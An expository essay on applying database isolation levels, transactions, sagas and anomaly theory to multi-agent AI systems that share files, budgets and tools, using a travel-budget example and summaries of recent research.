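# Which Intermediate States an AI Agent Should Be Allowed to Observe: Database Isolation Applied to Agents

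## Unfinished work and who can see it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can read files, query databases, send messages and buy things, and it works through a task in many steps with little human direction. Most sizable tasks leave things half-changed for a while. A coding agent may have renamed a function but not yet updated the code that calls it. A purchasing agent may have filled in an order that still needs a manager's approval, or placed one that it will cancel an hour later. Database engineers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s through isolation, a set of rules about which of one user's unfinished changes another user may see. In 2026, several papers began applying those rules to agents, whose unfinished work lasts much longer and may include an email or a payment that a database can't undo.

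### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the core cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model outputs either a final reply or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a directory. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a final reply. The growing text is the agent's context, and it contains everything the agent has learned about the world since the task began.

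The model only proposes actions. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness checks permissions and carries the actions out. Any rule about what an agent may see therefore fits naturally outside the model, in ordinary code that behaves the same way whatever the model writes.

Most of an agent's time goes into reasoning. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a stretch of model inference at seconds to minutes and a tool call at milliseconds, so other agents have plenty of time to change a file after one agent reads it and before that agent acts on it. Whole runs can last hours or days, and some pause altogether. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026) imagines a compliance agent that saves its findings and waits for a person's approval while its operators publish a stricter policy and rebuild the search index it relied on. By contrast,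 *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), a founding paper on database transactions, puts the typical airline or bank transaction of its day at a second or two.

The context is also nearly append-only. Codex keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that the provider can reuse the computation from the previous call. If the user switches working directories mid-session, Codex adds a message about the new directory and leaves the old message in place. The main exception is compaction, in which the harness replaces text that has grown too long with a shorter version. Compaction is meant to save room, and outdated facts can remain in the shorter version.

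Once an agent reads a value, that value stays in its context. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the result of a read an "immutable perception". If an agent reads a setting as v0 and somebody then changes it to v1, the agent keeps reasoning from v0 until the harness makes it read the setting again or notifies it of the change. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) shows the effect in a small shop project. An agent read a configuration file that set the free-shipping threshold at 100, and someone then lowered it to 50 without notifying the agent. When asked whether an order of 60 shipped free, the agent said no because it was still using the old threshold.

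They then measured it on 40 question-answering tasks. In each task, they planted a false sentence in a document, let the agent read it, and immediately restored the true sentence, so an agent that looked again would find the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20, 15 and 24 of the 40 tasks correctly. All three got all 40 right when the documents were left alone. Adding a notice that the file had changed raised the scores only to 26, 23 and 31. Every task included a planted change, so these scores measure the damage once a change has happened, not how often changes happen. They are still the right starting point, because the planted sentence was a state that someone later undid.

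Smaller models also tend to favour the old value. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, on the state of files that had changed since they were last reported in writing. The model scored 0.99 for values that were still current and 0.28 for outdated ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Long-term memory alone does not fix this. In traces from LightMem, a memory system for agents, *STALE* (2026) found old and new observations side by side, with no reliable step to decide which should guide the agent's next action.

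### Transactions and how they end

A transaction is a group of reads and writes meant to take effect as a whole or not at all. The usual example is a bank transfer, in which either both the debit and the credit must happen or neither. Gray traced the idea to contract law, where the parties negotiate for as long as they like and a single act, such as a joint signature, makes the deal binding. In a database, that act is the commit, which makes a transaction's effects final. An abort is the decision that the transaction will not take effect.

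When a transaction aborts, anything it has already written must be rolled back or compensated for. Rollback restores the earlier state. The database logs the old value of every item it changes, then works backwards through the log to restore those values. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one that cannot be rolled back. In Gray's example, an employee has been underpaid, so the first payment stands and a second makes up the difference. Unlike rollback, compensation leaves both the mistake and its correction visible, and anyone who saw the mistake may have acted on it before it was corrected.

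Gray also described actions that nobody can undo, such as a cash machine paying out notes. His rule for these was staging, in which the system records the intended action and releases it only once the transaction has committed.

Gray argued that updates that can be undone should be hidden from other transactions until the transaction that made them commits. Suppose one transaction reads what another has written, and the writer then aborts. Undoing the writer now means undoing the reader too, but the reader may already have committed, and a committed transaction cannot be undone.

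The argument is sound, but it requires a system in which hiding the updates is possible and practical for as long as the transaction runs. Gray's example of where this fails is a travel agent. The customer thinks of a trip as one transaction, but the airline, the car rental company and the hotel each treat their own booking as a complete and binding transaction. The agent cannot undo a booking alone and has to ask for a cancellation. Until then, the outside world can see the booking even though the trip is still undecided. Gray wrote that the transaction concept "crumbles" under this example. Six years later, *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) named such arrangements. A saga is a long transaction split into a sequence of short ones, and the system guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. The drawback is that others can see each step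 as soon as it commits, well before the saga is over.

### Which states, and which observers

An agent at work produces five sorts of state that are not final, or were not at the time.

- Its own pending writes: whatever it has changed and not yet committed. A coding agent that edits a file and opens it again expects to find the edit there.
- Another agent's pending writes. Reading them is what database engineers call a dirty read.
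- An intermediate version, later overwritten. An agent puts a placeholder address in a configuration file, replaces it ten minutes later, and commits. The transaction succeeded, yet anyone who read the file during those ten minutes holds a value that was never part of the result.
- Aborted state: what a transaction wrote before it aborted. Rollback clears it from the database, though not from the context of an agent that has read it.
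- Compensated effects that leave traces. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the case of an offer that reaches a supplier. The agent withdraws the offer, but the supplier has already acted on it, and nothing the agent can do will reach that action.

Who can see an intermediate state depends on where it is stored. An agent's context is private to that agent. Mraz and colleagues note that a local copy of a code repository keeps unfinished edits out of the shared repository but doesn't hide them from other agents working in the same copy. An effect on a third-party service is immediately visible to everyone with access to it.

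An agent's unfinished work has three kinds of observer. The first is the acting agent itself, which needs to know what it has already done to decide its next step. The second is other agents, which share files, budgets and calendars with it. The third is the monitor, a person or program that watches an agent's actions in order to approve, stop or audit them. Unlike the other two, the monitor has no task of its own to finish. The companies an agent books with also see what it does, but they aren't part of a shared system that could decide what to show them.

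### A trip on 1,500 euros

Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a 900 euro flight and a 700 euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but the total of 1,600 euros is over budget, so the agent aborts the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the traveller is left with a ticket for a cancelled trip even though every operation worked correctly.

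Their story has one agent. We can add a second agent that arranges the traveller's meetings and pays for them out of the same 1,500 euros, and a monitor that reads every tool call and can block any of them. We also assume that the hotel refunds the full amount. The system can show the second agent pending bookings or only what a completed trip has committed.

| Moment | Acting agent | Second agent, pending state shown | Second agent, committed state only | Monitor |
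|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both requests sent, no reply | Two requests, no results | A flight and a hotel on request | No trip, 1,500 euros free | Two open calls, each within budget |
| Flight confirmed, hotel still open | 900 euros spent, 600 left | A flight, and a hotel on request | No trip, 1,500 euros free | One charge, one open call |
| Both confirmed | 1,600 euros spent, 100 too many | A flight and a hotel | No trip, 1,500 euros free | Two charges that break the budget together |
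| Trip aborted, hotel cancelled | Two confirmations, one cancellation, one refused refund | A flight and no hotel | No trip, 1,500 euros free | The full sequence of calls |

The acting agent needs to see its own pending bookings because neither exceeds the budget alone, and the agent can detect the overrun only by adding them together. After the abort, the same record can mislead it. The hotel's confirmation is still in the context above its cancellation, and an agent that relies on the confirmation will tell the traveller the hotel is booked. Restoring the context to its state before the bookings would remove that risk but create a worse one, because the agent would no longer know about the ticket and might well buy another.

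Both settings are bad for the second agent. If it sees pending state at the third moment, it invites a client to breakfast at a hotel where the traveller will not be staying. Trofimov and Novikov describe a similar case, in which one branch of a workflow sends invitations that name a room and another branch then gives up the reservation. If the second agent sees only committed state, it never sees the hotel and sends no such invitation. But it treats 1,500 euros as free throughout, and it can commit 800 of them to a meeting room when only 600 remain.

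The last row is hard to reconcile with the database tradition. Under Gray's definition, no effect of an aborted transaction is ever visible to other transactions. Here the trip was aborted, but the 900 euros are gone. A view that omits everything the aborted trip did is false unless someone records the surviving ticket as a separate committed fact.

The monitor has the strongest reason to look early, because it can prevent the loss only before the airline issues the ticket, in the first row, when nothing has committed. It also has to look at both calls together, because a monitor that checks purchases one by one will approve 900 euros and then 700. But looking early can cause false alarms. A monitor that treats pending state as final will report that the trip cost 1,600 euros and exceeded the budget by 100, when it ended up costing 900, and people will ignore the monitor after enough reports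 like that. An auditor who arrives afterwards has to find out whether a ticket survived the cancellation. If the airline's booking tool gives no evidence of that, then, as Trofimov and Novikov argue, nobody can establish it from the agent's side, whatever the monitor's permissions.

### Four answers

The strictest rule lets each observer see only committed state. Yang and colleagues define isolation for agents in those terms: "no agent should observe another agent's incomplete operation sequence". Under this rule, the client would not receive the breakfast invitation.

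Lyu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. Many systems that agents work on, such as a live server cluster, have no private copy in which to hide a change, so writes take effect at once. They therefore let agents work with pending state, and they notify an agent when something it has read changes. They trust the model to judge whether the change matters and to repair the steps that depended on it. In the hotel example, the second agent would see the hotel and later be notified that it was gone.

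A third answer is to decide what an agent may see based on what it is going to do. Mozafari applies this reasoning to prompts, policies and search indexes that change while a workflow is running. A research assistant might take the freshest compatible versions, while a compliance report might need one fixed set from beginning to end. In the trip example, an agent drafting a list of possible restaurants could look at the pending hotel, but an agent about to pay a deposit could not.

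The fourth answer places few restrictions on reads and instead controls external effects, which are changes made outside any system that could undo them. Trofimov and Novikov care whether the effects that survive are consistent with how the workflow ended. In their example, that would mean getting a price quote, or placing a hold that expires by itself, before paying for a nonrefundable ticket.

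## What each isolation level lets a reader see

Database engineers define an isolation level by the anomalies it excludes. An anomaly is a pattern of reads and writes that can produce wrong results, such as one transaction reading a value that another has written but not yet committed. Databases offer several levels because strict isolation slows transactions down by making them wait for one another or start again. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic definition and classification of data anomalies in DBMS*, list MySQL and PostgreSQL among the databases whose default setting is weaker than the strictest level, so these defaults allow some anomalies.

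### The four standard levels

The best-known definitions come from SQL-92, the 1992 edition of the ANSI SQL standard. It describes three anomalies, which it calls phenomena.

- Dirty read: a transaction changes an item, and another transaction reads the item before the change commits or aborts. If it aborts, the reader holds a value that never officially existed.
- Non-repeatable read: a transaction reads an item, another transaction changes or deletes it and commits, and the reader gets a different answer on looking again.
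- Phantom: a transaction searches for every item that meets some condition, another transaction adds a matching item and commits, and the same search now returns a different set.

The weakest level, read uncommitted, permits dirty reads, non-repeatable reads and phantoms. Read committed excludes dirty reads, and repeatable read also excludes non-repeatable reads. Serializable excludes all three. The SQL standard separately requires that committed serializable transactions have the same result as if they had run one at a time in some order.

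Suppose a database holds what is left of the traveller's 1,500 euros and can roll back changes to that amount. The trip agent has chosen a 900 euro flight and written 600 but has not committed. Under read uncommitted, the agent arranging meetings can read 600. Under read committed, it reads 1,500 now and 600 once the trip agent commits, so two reads within one task can return different amounts. Under repeatable read, it gets the same amount each time, but if it lists the traveller's bookings twice, a new booking can still appear in the second list.

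### Gaps in the standard

Three years later, Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, showed that these definitions were both ambiguous and incomplete. They wrote out the order of events in a shorthand that engineers still use. In it, w1(x, 10) means that transaction 1 writes 10 to item x, r2(x, 10) means that transaction 2 reads 10 from x, and c1 and a1 mean that transaction 1 commits or aborts. A sequence of such events is a history. In one of theirs, accounts x and y hold 50 each, and transaction 1 moves 40 from x to y while transaction 2 adds up the two balances. Without transaction 1's own reads, it runs:

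`w1(x, 10) r2(x, 10) r2(y, 50) c2 w1(y, 90) c1`

The accounts always hold 100 between them, but transaction 2 finds 60. On a strict reading of the standard, this isn't a dirty read, because the harm the standard describes requires transaction 1 to abort, and here both transactions commit. Neither transaction reads an item twice or repeats a search, so the other two phenomena, non-repeatable reads and phantoms, are also absent. Yet transaction 2 reports a total it could not have found if the transactions had run one at a time, in either order. Berenson and colleagues concluded that the standard has to forbid every read of uncommitted data, whether the transactions commit or abort.

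"A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels" also describes four anomalies that the standard doesn't name. One is the dirty write, in which a transaction overwrites another's uncommitted value. If one transaction sets x and y to 1 while another sets both to 2, and their writes interleave, x can end up as 2 and y as 1.

A lost update occurs when a transaction writes a value based on an old read and wipes out somebody else's change. Let b be the amount left, transaction 1 the trip agent buying its 900 euro flight, and transaction 2 the meetings agent paying 800 euros for a room:

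`r1(b, 1500) r2(b, 1500) w2(b, 700) c2 w1(b, 600) c1`

The agents have spent 1,700 euros, and the database shows 600 left. Read committed permits this, since neither agent ever read an uncommitted value.

Read skew can occur in the bank example even without a dirty read. The reader sees account x at 50, the transfer commits, and the reader then sees account y at 90. It reports a total of 140, which combines a balance from before the transfer with one from after it.

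Write skew needs two items and a rule that connects them. Suppose the database records spending on the trip as t and spending on meetings as m, and the two must not exceed 1,500 together:

`r1(t, 0) r1(m, 0) r2(t, 0) r2(m, 0) w1(t, 900) w2(m, 800) c1 c2`

Each agent checks the spending limit before it buys and correctly concludes, from the numbers it has read, that its purchase is allowed. Neither overwrites the other's figure, but together their purchases put spending 200 euros over the limit.

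### Snapshot isolation

The same paper defined snapshot isolation, a level that does not fit among the standard four. Each transaction reads the committed state as of its start, plus its own writes. When it tries to commit, the system aborts it if another transaction that committed in the meantime wrote any of the same items. Berenson and colleagues call this rule first-committer-wins.

Snapshot isolation stops the lost update, because both agents write b and the later one aborts. It doesn't stop the write skew, where one agent writes t and the other writes m. It therefore protects the traveller's budget only if the budget is stored as one balance rather than as two spending totals, a choice most people wouldn't expect to matter.

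Snapshot isolation is stronger than read committed. It is neither stronger nor weaker than repeatable read, which excludes write skew but lets a repeated search return new items. Under snapshot isolation, a repeated search returns the same items because the reader keeps using the same snapshot. However, transactions can still break a rule that depends on a search. Berenson and colleagues give the example of a rule that a set of tasks may take at most 8 hours. Two transactions each find 7 hours of tasks, and each adds a 1-hour task. The total is now 9 hours, but the check at commit misses this because the transactions added different items.

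Oddly, snapshot isolation passes all three of the standard's tests for serializable if the standard is read strictly. Adya, Liskov and O'Neil note in *A New Basis for an SQL Isolation Level Standard* that Oracle offered a variant of snapshot isolation under the name "Serializable".

Berenson and colleagues thought that a long transaction competing with short ones for the same items would probably abort, because another transaction is likely to commit a change to one of those items first. An agent that spends an hour rearranging a busy shared calendar would face the same problem.

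### Dependencies and cycles

The repairs of 1995 had a cost. By forbidding every read of uncommitted data, they also forbade reads that do no harm. Adya (1999), in *Weak Consistency*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, gives a version of the bank transfer in which transaction 2 reads later. Again without transaction 1's own reads, it runs:

`w1(x, 10) w1(y, 90) r2(x, 10) r2(y, 90) c1 c2`

Transaction 2 reads both balances while they are pending and gets the correct total of 100. The outcome is the same as if transaction 2 had run after transaction 1. Berenson and colleagues themselves called their definitions disguised locking, meaning that they permit only what a database that uses locks would permit. Adya wanted definitions that would also fit databases that work without locking.

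Li and colleagues counted 18 anomalies in the literature and added 22 of their own. They argue that there are infinitely many, because longer chains of transactions and items keep producing new ones. Adya instead looked for what all the bad histories have in common, and described it using three ways in which one transaction can relate to another, where each write creates a new version of an item.

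- Write-read dependency: T1 writes a version and T2 reads it.
- Write-write dependency: T1 writes a version and T2 writes the next one.
- Read-write dependency, or anti-dependency: T1 reads a version and T2 writes the next one.

In all three cases, an arrow from T1 to T2 means that T1 has to come before T2 in any one-at-a-time order that gives the same result. For an anti-dependency, T1 has to come first because it did not see T2's change. If the arrows among the committed transactions form a cycle, no such order exists.

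The same scheme applies to searches, so it also covers phantoms. Adya treats an item that nobody has added yet as having an "unborn" version. A search that doesn't find the item has in effect read that version, so whoever adds a matching item later creates an anti-dependency.

Adya then names the patterns to exclude. G0 is a cycle made up only of write-write arrows. G1 has three parts, and the simplest is G1a, the aborted read, in which a transaction commits after reading something from a transaction that aborts. If the trip agent writes the balance after choosing a flight and then gives up the trip, the history is:

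`w1(b, 600) r2(b, 600) a1 c2`

The meetings agent turns down an 800 euro room because it believes only 600 euros are left. Rollback restores the balance to 1,500 euros, but the agent has already committed its decision.

G1b, the intermediate read, can happen even when everybody commits. Suppose that the trip agent first picks the 900 euro flight, then finds one for 500 and switches:

`w1(b, 600) r2(b, 600) w1(b, 1000) c1 c2`

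The trip succeeded, and no committed state ever had a balance of 600. Adya's own example is a company that takes orders through a web form. A program that reads the form before the customer finishes filling it in may process an incomplete order.

G1c, circular information flow, is a cycle of write-read and write-write arrows with no anti-dependencies. Adya illustrates it with two sales agents that both try to claim the same 100 tickets, each programmed to back off if it sees a rival claim. If each can see the other's pending claim, both back off and nobody gets the tickets. Excluding G1c lets information flow only one way between them, so at least one will go ahead.

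The last pattern, G2, is a cycle that contains at least one anti-dependency. The write skew above is an example. The trip agent read m before the meetings agent changed it, and the meetings agent read t before the trip agent changed it, so each has to come before the other.

The three main levels are PL-1, PL-2 and PL-3, where PL stands for "portable level". PL-1 excludes G0. PL-2 excludes G1, and therefore also G0, because G0 is a special case of G1c. PL-3 excludes G1 and G2, which amounts to serializability. Another level, PL-2.99, corresponds to repeatable read and permits cycles only where an anti-dependency comes from a search. The table shows what each level means for transactions that commit.

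| Anomaly | Read uncommitted (PL-1) | Read committed (PL-2) | Repeatable read (PL-2.99) | Snapshot isolation | Serializable (PL-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write cycle (G0) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Aborted read (G1a) | Possible | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Intermediate read (G1b) | Possible | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Circular information flow (G1c) | Possible | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
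| Lost update | Possible | Possible | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Non-repeatable read | Possible | Possible | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Read skew | Possible | Possible | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Phantom | Possible | Possible | Possible | Sometimes possible | Excluded |
| Write skew | Possible | Possible | Excluded | Possible | Excluded |

Read skew produces a cycle with exactly one anti-dependency, while write skew needs two. Adya therefore defined a level called PL-2+, which excludes G1 and every cycle with exactly one anti-dependency, and proved that it is the weakest level at which a transaction always reads a consistent state, provided that the transactions that make changes are serializable. An agent that only compiles a spending report could use PL-2+, but an agent that spends the money needs a stronger level because PL-2+ allows write skew.

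That proviso about the other transactions applies even at PL-3, the highest level. Adya describes a database where x is 25, y is 20 and the limit z is 50, and z must be at least x + y. One transaction changes x to 40 and y to 10. Another, running at PL-2, reads the old x and the new y, adds them up and lowers z to 35. A third transaction, running at PL-3, then reads an x and y that add up to 50 and a limit of 35. It got the isolation PL-3 promises, but the second transaction had already written a wrong limit. So an agent running at PL-3 can still read inconsistent data if other agents update the same database at lower levels.

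### When a reader may commit

PL-2 doesn't forbid an agent to read pending state. It forbids the agent to commit if what it read later disappears or turns out to be an intermediate version. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), in *The Problem*, the opening chapter of their textbook on concurrency control and recovery, had worked out how a database can keep to the part of this rule that concerns aborts. They call an execution recoverable if every transaction that commits does so only after all the transactions it read from have committed. This history is not recoverable:

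`w1(b, 600) r2(b, 600) c2 a1`

Gray warned about this case. The trip aborts, and the database can no longer undo the meetings agent's commit, although the 600 it relied on was false. A test for serializability alone would miss the problem, as lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich show with a similar history. Once transaction 1 has aborted, only one committed transaction is left, and a single transaction is always serializable.

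The remedy is to hold back the reader's commit:

`w1(b, 600) r2(b, 600) c1 c2`

The meetings agent reads the same pending value at the same early moment, without harm. If the trip had aborted instead, the database would have aborted the meetings agent too, but the agent would not have broken a promise because it had not yet made any. Reading early is safe in this sense for any agent that can wait to finish until the transaction it read from has committed or aborted.

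One abort can force another, which is called a cascading abort, and the chain can be long. *Schedule Properties*, a set of lecture notes from the University of New South Wales, shows three transactions in which the first abort forces the second, and the second forces the third, even though the third transaction shares no data with the first. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman warn that the number of aborts is uncontrollable and that the database has to track what each transaction read and which transaction wrote it. Databases in practice therefore follow a stricter rule and let transactions read only committed values, which prevents cascading aborts.

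A still stricter rule also restricts overwriting. An execution is strict if no transaction reads or overwrites an item until the transaction that last wrote it has committed or aborted. Suppose the rule is not enforced, and the trip agent writes 600 over the original 1,500, the meetings agent writes 700 over that, and the trip then aborts. Restoring the value from before the trip's write would bring back 1,500 and erase the meetings agent's work. If the database leaves the 700 alone and the meetings agent also aborts, restoring the value from before its write would bring back the 600 from the aborted trip. Under strictness, the database can safely undo a write by restoring the previous value. Adya objects that strictness is a convenience for databases that overwrite values in place, and that a system that keeps new values aside until commit can do without it.

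All of this assumes that the database can track every dependency. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman describe a case where it can't. A transaction prints a result on a terminal before it commits, a person reads the result and types something based on it into a second transaction, and the first transaction aborts. The second should abort too, but the database has no record connecting them. They propose holding all output until commit. This fails when a transaction shows the user something and then asks a question about it, because the user can't answer without seeing the uncommitted output. An agent that shows a draft itinerary and asks whether to book it has the same problem. Two agents that exchange messages outside the database also create dependencies it can't track. Under the textbook's rules, transactions may exchange messages only if the database stores them.

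### How databases enforce the levels

The oldest method is locking. A transaction takes a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing it. Several transactions can hold a shared lock on the same item at once, but an exclusive lock blocks all others. Under two-phase locking, a transaction that has released any lock may not take another, which guarantees serializability. Berenson and colleagues show that the four standard levels differ only in how transactions lock what they read. At every level, transactions hold their write locks until they commit or abort. Read uncommitted requires no read locks. At read committed, a transaction holds a read lock only while reading. At repeatable read, it holds read locks on individual items until it ends but releases locks on search conditions early, which allows phantoms. At serializable, it holds both kinds of read lock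 until it ends.

Locks suit transactions that last a second. If the trip agent locks the budget and then reasons about hotels for two minutes, the meetings agent waits for two minutes. If it is waiting for a manager's approval, the meetings agent may wait until the next day.

Optimistic validation lets every transaction proceed on private copies of the data. When a transaction tries to commit, the database checks its reads and writes for conflicts with those of other transactions. Suppose the meetings agent has read the budget and is still working when the trip agent tries to commit a change to it. Backward validation compares the trip agent's transaction only with transactions that have already committed, so the trip agent commits, and the meetings agent aborts later because the budget it read is out of date. Forward validation compares the trip agent's transaction with those still running,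 and aborts the trip agent because the meetings agent has read the budget.

Either way, some work is wasted. In Adya's simulations, serializability reduced throughput by only about 10 percent, even under very heavy contention with an abort rate above 100 percent. But restarting a transaction took little work in the simulated system, and Adya found that the penalty became significant when contention was high and restarts took a lot of work. A restarted agent has to repeat its reasoning, so the 10 percent figure probably doesn't apply to agents.

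A third method is to store several versions of each item. A writer adds a new version, and a reader that started earlier keeps using the old one, so neither has to wait. In the read skew example, the reader would see account y at 50, its value when the reader began, and would report the correct 100. Snapshot isolation combines stored versions with an optimistic check on writes. The reader always sees consistent data, but that data gets older the longer the reader works. This hardly matters for a bank transaction, but an agent that works from one snapshot for six hours may finish with information that is six hours out of date.

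### Readers that never commit

Adya's main levels restrict only transactions that commit. Consider the meetings agent once more:

`w1(b, 600) r2(b, 600) a1 a2`

Suppose a transaction reads an uncommitted balance that is later rolled back, and the database aborts the reader too. Since neither transaction committed, this history satisfies PL-3, the strictest level. Adya, Liskov and O'Neil count allowing such reads as an advantage, because optimistic databases can let transactions proceed and resolve conflicts later. The 1995 definitions are stricter and forbid the dirty read itself, even if both transactions later abort.

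Adya also recognized that a transaction that reads inconsistent data may crash, or show a user something false, before the database can abort it. One example in the thesis has two circular lists that must always contain the same keys. A transaction adds a new key to both lists. A second transaction reads the key from the updated copy of one list and looks for it in an outdated copy of the other. It loops forever without finding the key, and because it never tries to commit, the database never rejects it.

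Adya defined a parallel set of levels for transactions that are still running. EPL-2 forbids them to read uncommitted values, and EPL-3 also requires that what they have read so far be consistent with running the transactions one at a time in some order. Opacity is a related guarantee that covers running and aborted transactions as well as committed ones.

What an ordinary program read before an abort usually doesn't matter afterwards, because the program starts again and reads everything afresh. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman warn that the second attempt may read a different state and show the user different output, so the database can't reuse the answers that the user typed the first time. A harness that restarts the meetings agent with its old context reuses old input in a very similar way. The figure of 600 is still in the context, so the agent can act on it without reading the database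 again. When the agent commits, the history will contain no read of that figure, so none of these definitions can rule out its use.

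## The case for showing agents only committed state

On the strictest view, other agents should see an agent's edits, bookings and notes only after it commits them. Yang and colleagues defend this view in a position paper for ICML 2026. They argue that isolation failures cause many of the problems in multi-agent systems that developers often blame on poor communication between agents, and that developers should fix these problems with explicit rules about shared state rather than better prompts.

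The claim covers only agents that read or change shared state while they reason, such as a code repository, a common memory or each other's mailboxes. Agents that work on separate inputs rarely interfere with each other, and their problems are more likely to come from weak reasoning or planning.

### Four hazards

The position paper describes four ways in which agents that each do their own job correctly can still produce a wrong result together.

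- Stale read: one agent reads a configuration file and writes a program that uses the network addresses listed there. Another agent changes the addresses before the program is finished.
- Lost update: two agents read the same version of a file. One speeds up a function and the other fixes a bug in a different function. Whichever agent saves last erases the other's work.
- Stale correction: one agent broadcasts a plan and a second agent sends a correction, but a third has already started on the original plan.
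- Action-message desynchronization: in a game such as Minecraft, an agent acts on a message about what the world is going to look like, after another agent has already changed the world in a way that makes the message wrong.

Only the game example clearly involves pending state. In the stale read and the lost update, the agents may have read only committed data. A system that did nothing but hide pending writes would still allow both, as the read committed isolation level does in a database.

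Yang and colleagues define isolation in two ways. The first definition bans agents from observing another agent's incomplete operations. The second, their formal definition, is serializability, which requires the outcome to match some order in which the agents run one at a time. The hazards they describe call for this stronger definition. The case for showing agents only committed state is therefore convincing only if the system also checks, before an agent commits, that the data the agent read is still current.

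Supporters of showing agents only committed state think the isolation level should depend on the task. They think agents that edit one codebase may need serializability, because conflicting edits can corrupt the code without anyone noticing. For a debate where each agent mostly writes its own arguments, they would accept read committed.

### Replies to other approaches

Some developers expect capable models to resolve conflicts themselves, and AutoGen, a framework in which agents coordinate through conversation, relies on this to some extent. Yang and colleagues reply that with enough agents a conflict is almost certain, however good the model is. They add that negotiating in natural language uses expensive inference, and that nobody can debug or audit a coordination rule that exists only in a model's weights. Their argument that conflicts are almost certain is weaker than it looks, because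 frequent conflicts do little harm if the agents handle them well, and Lyu and colleagues' notifications depend on agents doing so. The auditing argument is stronger, because a database that rejects a commit can record which read was out of date, and an engineer can check that record later.

Others think that existing database techniques are enough. Yang and colleagues accept the principles but think the techniques need changes, because long inference means that locks are held for longer and aborts throw away more work. They suggest telling an aborted agent what went wrong, for instance that another agent changed the function it was editing, so it can revise its plan before retrying. They also suggest saving the model's internal computation at checkpoints so it can resume partway through.

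A third approach is eventual consistency, in which copies of the data may differ for a while but end up the same. Some systems achieve this with CRDTs, data types designed so that concurrent edits always merge to one result. Yang and colleagues object that copies can agree and still be wrong. *CodeCRDT* (2025) provides evidence for this objection from a system in which several agents write code into one shared document. Their edits always merged without failure, but a manual inspection of 60 of the 600 runs found semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types, at a rate of roughly 5 to 10 percent. This figure is preliminary because the sample was small and the rate varied widely between tasks.

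### Read, generate, write

Khan (2026) formalized this argument in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. In the model, agents share named memory cells and a registry of available tools. In each operation, an agent reads some cells and the registry, generates its output, and then writes its results in a single step. The generation phase distinguishes the model from ordinary database theory, because it can last seconds or minutes, and during that time the system usually doesn't protect what the agent has read.

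Khan gives a constructed example. A flight agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and starts drafting the reservation. While it works, the traveller moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books 14 June. Khan calls this stale generation and defines it precisely. Let i and j be operations by different agents, where i reads a cell that j writes. Stale generation occurs if

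`read_time(i) < write_time(j) < write_time(i)`

and the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote.

The model has five anomalies, and Khan arranges four of them into levels. L0 excludes no anomalies, and each higher level keeps the exclusions of the level below it.

| Anomaly | What happens | Lowest level that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent writes a result based on a value that changed while it was generating | L1 |
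| Causal cascade | An operation stands although one it depended on has been aborted | L2 |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended | L3 |
| Phantom tool | An agent calls a tool that disappeared after the agent chose it | L4 |
| Split view | Two agents read different values of one item from different copies of the memory | Outside the levels |

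Khan treats split view separately because it requires more than one copy of the memory, and the main model has only one. The other four can be added one at a time in 24 orders, and Khan chose one on practical grounds. A company whose tools change every day might want to exclude phantom tools first.

Causal cascade shows a limit of the committed-only rule. In Khan's smallest example, an operation commits a value, a second operation reads it and commits, and then the system withdraws the first. The second operation read only committed state, but it still relied on a result that was later withdrawn. The same thing can happen whenever a saga compensates for a finished step. L2 records each operation's direct and indirect dependencies, and when it withdraws an operation, it also withdraws everything that depended on it. This works for database records, but it can't undo an email that a dependent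 operation has already sent.

Tool-effect reordering can occur with a single agent. Khan reproduced it in LangGraph, a widely used open-source framework for building agents. When a model issues several tool calls at once, LangGraph's standard tool runner starts them simultaneously, and each takes effect when it finishes. In Khan's test, a model issued five calls in order, beginning with creating a database and ending with sending live traffic to it. The last call finished first, so the traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. The tools were simulations with artificial delays, but the tool runner and the model's calls were real. The transcript did not show the problem because LangGraph lists results in the order of the calls. L3 prevents the reordering by releasing the effects in call order as well.

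### Why a snapshot is not enough

An agent can work from an accurate snapshot and still commit a result based on outdated data. Khan tested the condition that every value an operation reads must be the latest one at the moment of reading. A model checker, which searches possible histories, found one that meets this condition but still contains stale generation. One agent reads an empty cell at time 0, another writes to the cell at time 1, and at time 2 the first agent commits a result based on its earlier read.

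Standard snapshot isolation doesn't help the flight agent either, because it compares only the transactions' writes, and here the traveller's agent wrote the date while the flight agent wrote a booking. L1 therefore adds a requirement about reads. Khan proved that in any history without stale generation, the data each operation reads either stays unchanged until the operation commits or is overwritten only with the same values. A system can enforce this with locks or by checking the reads at commit.

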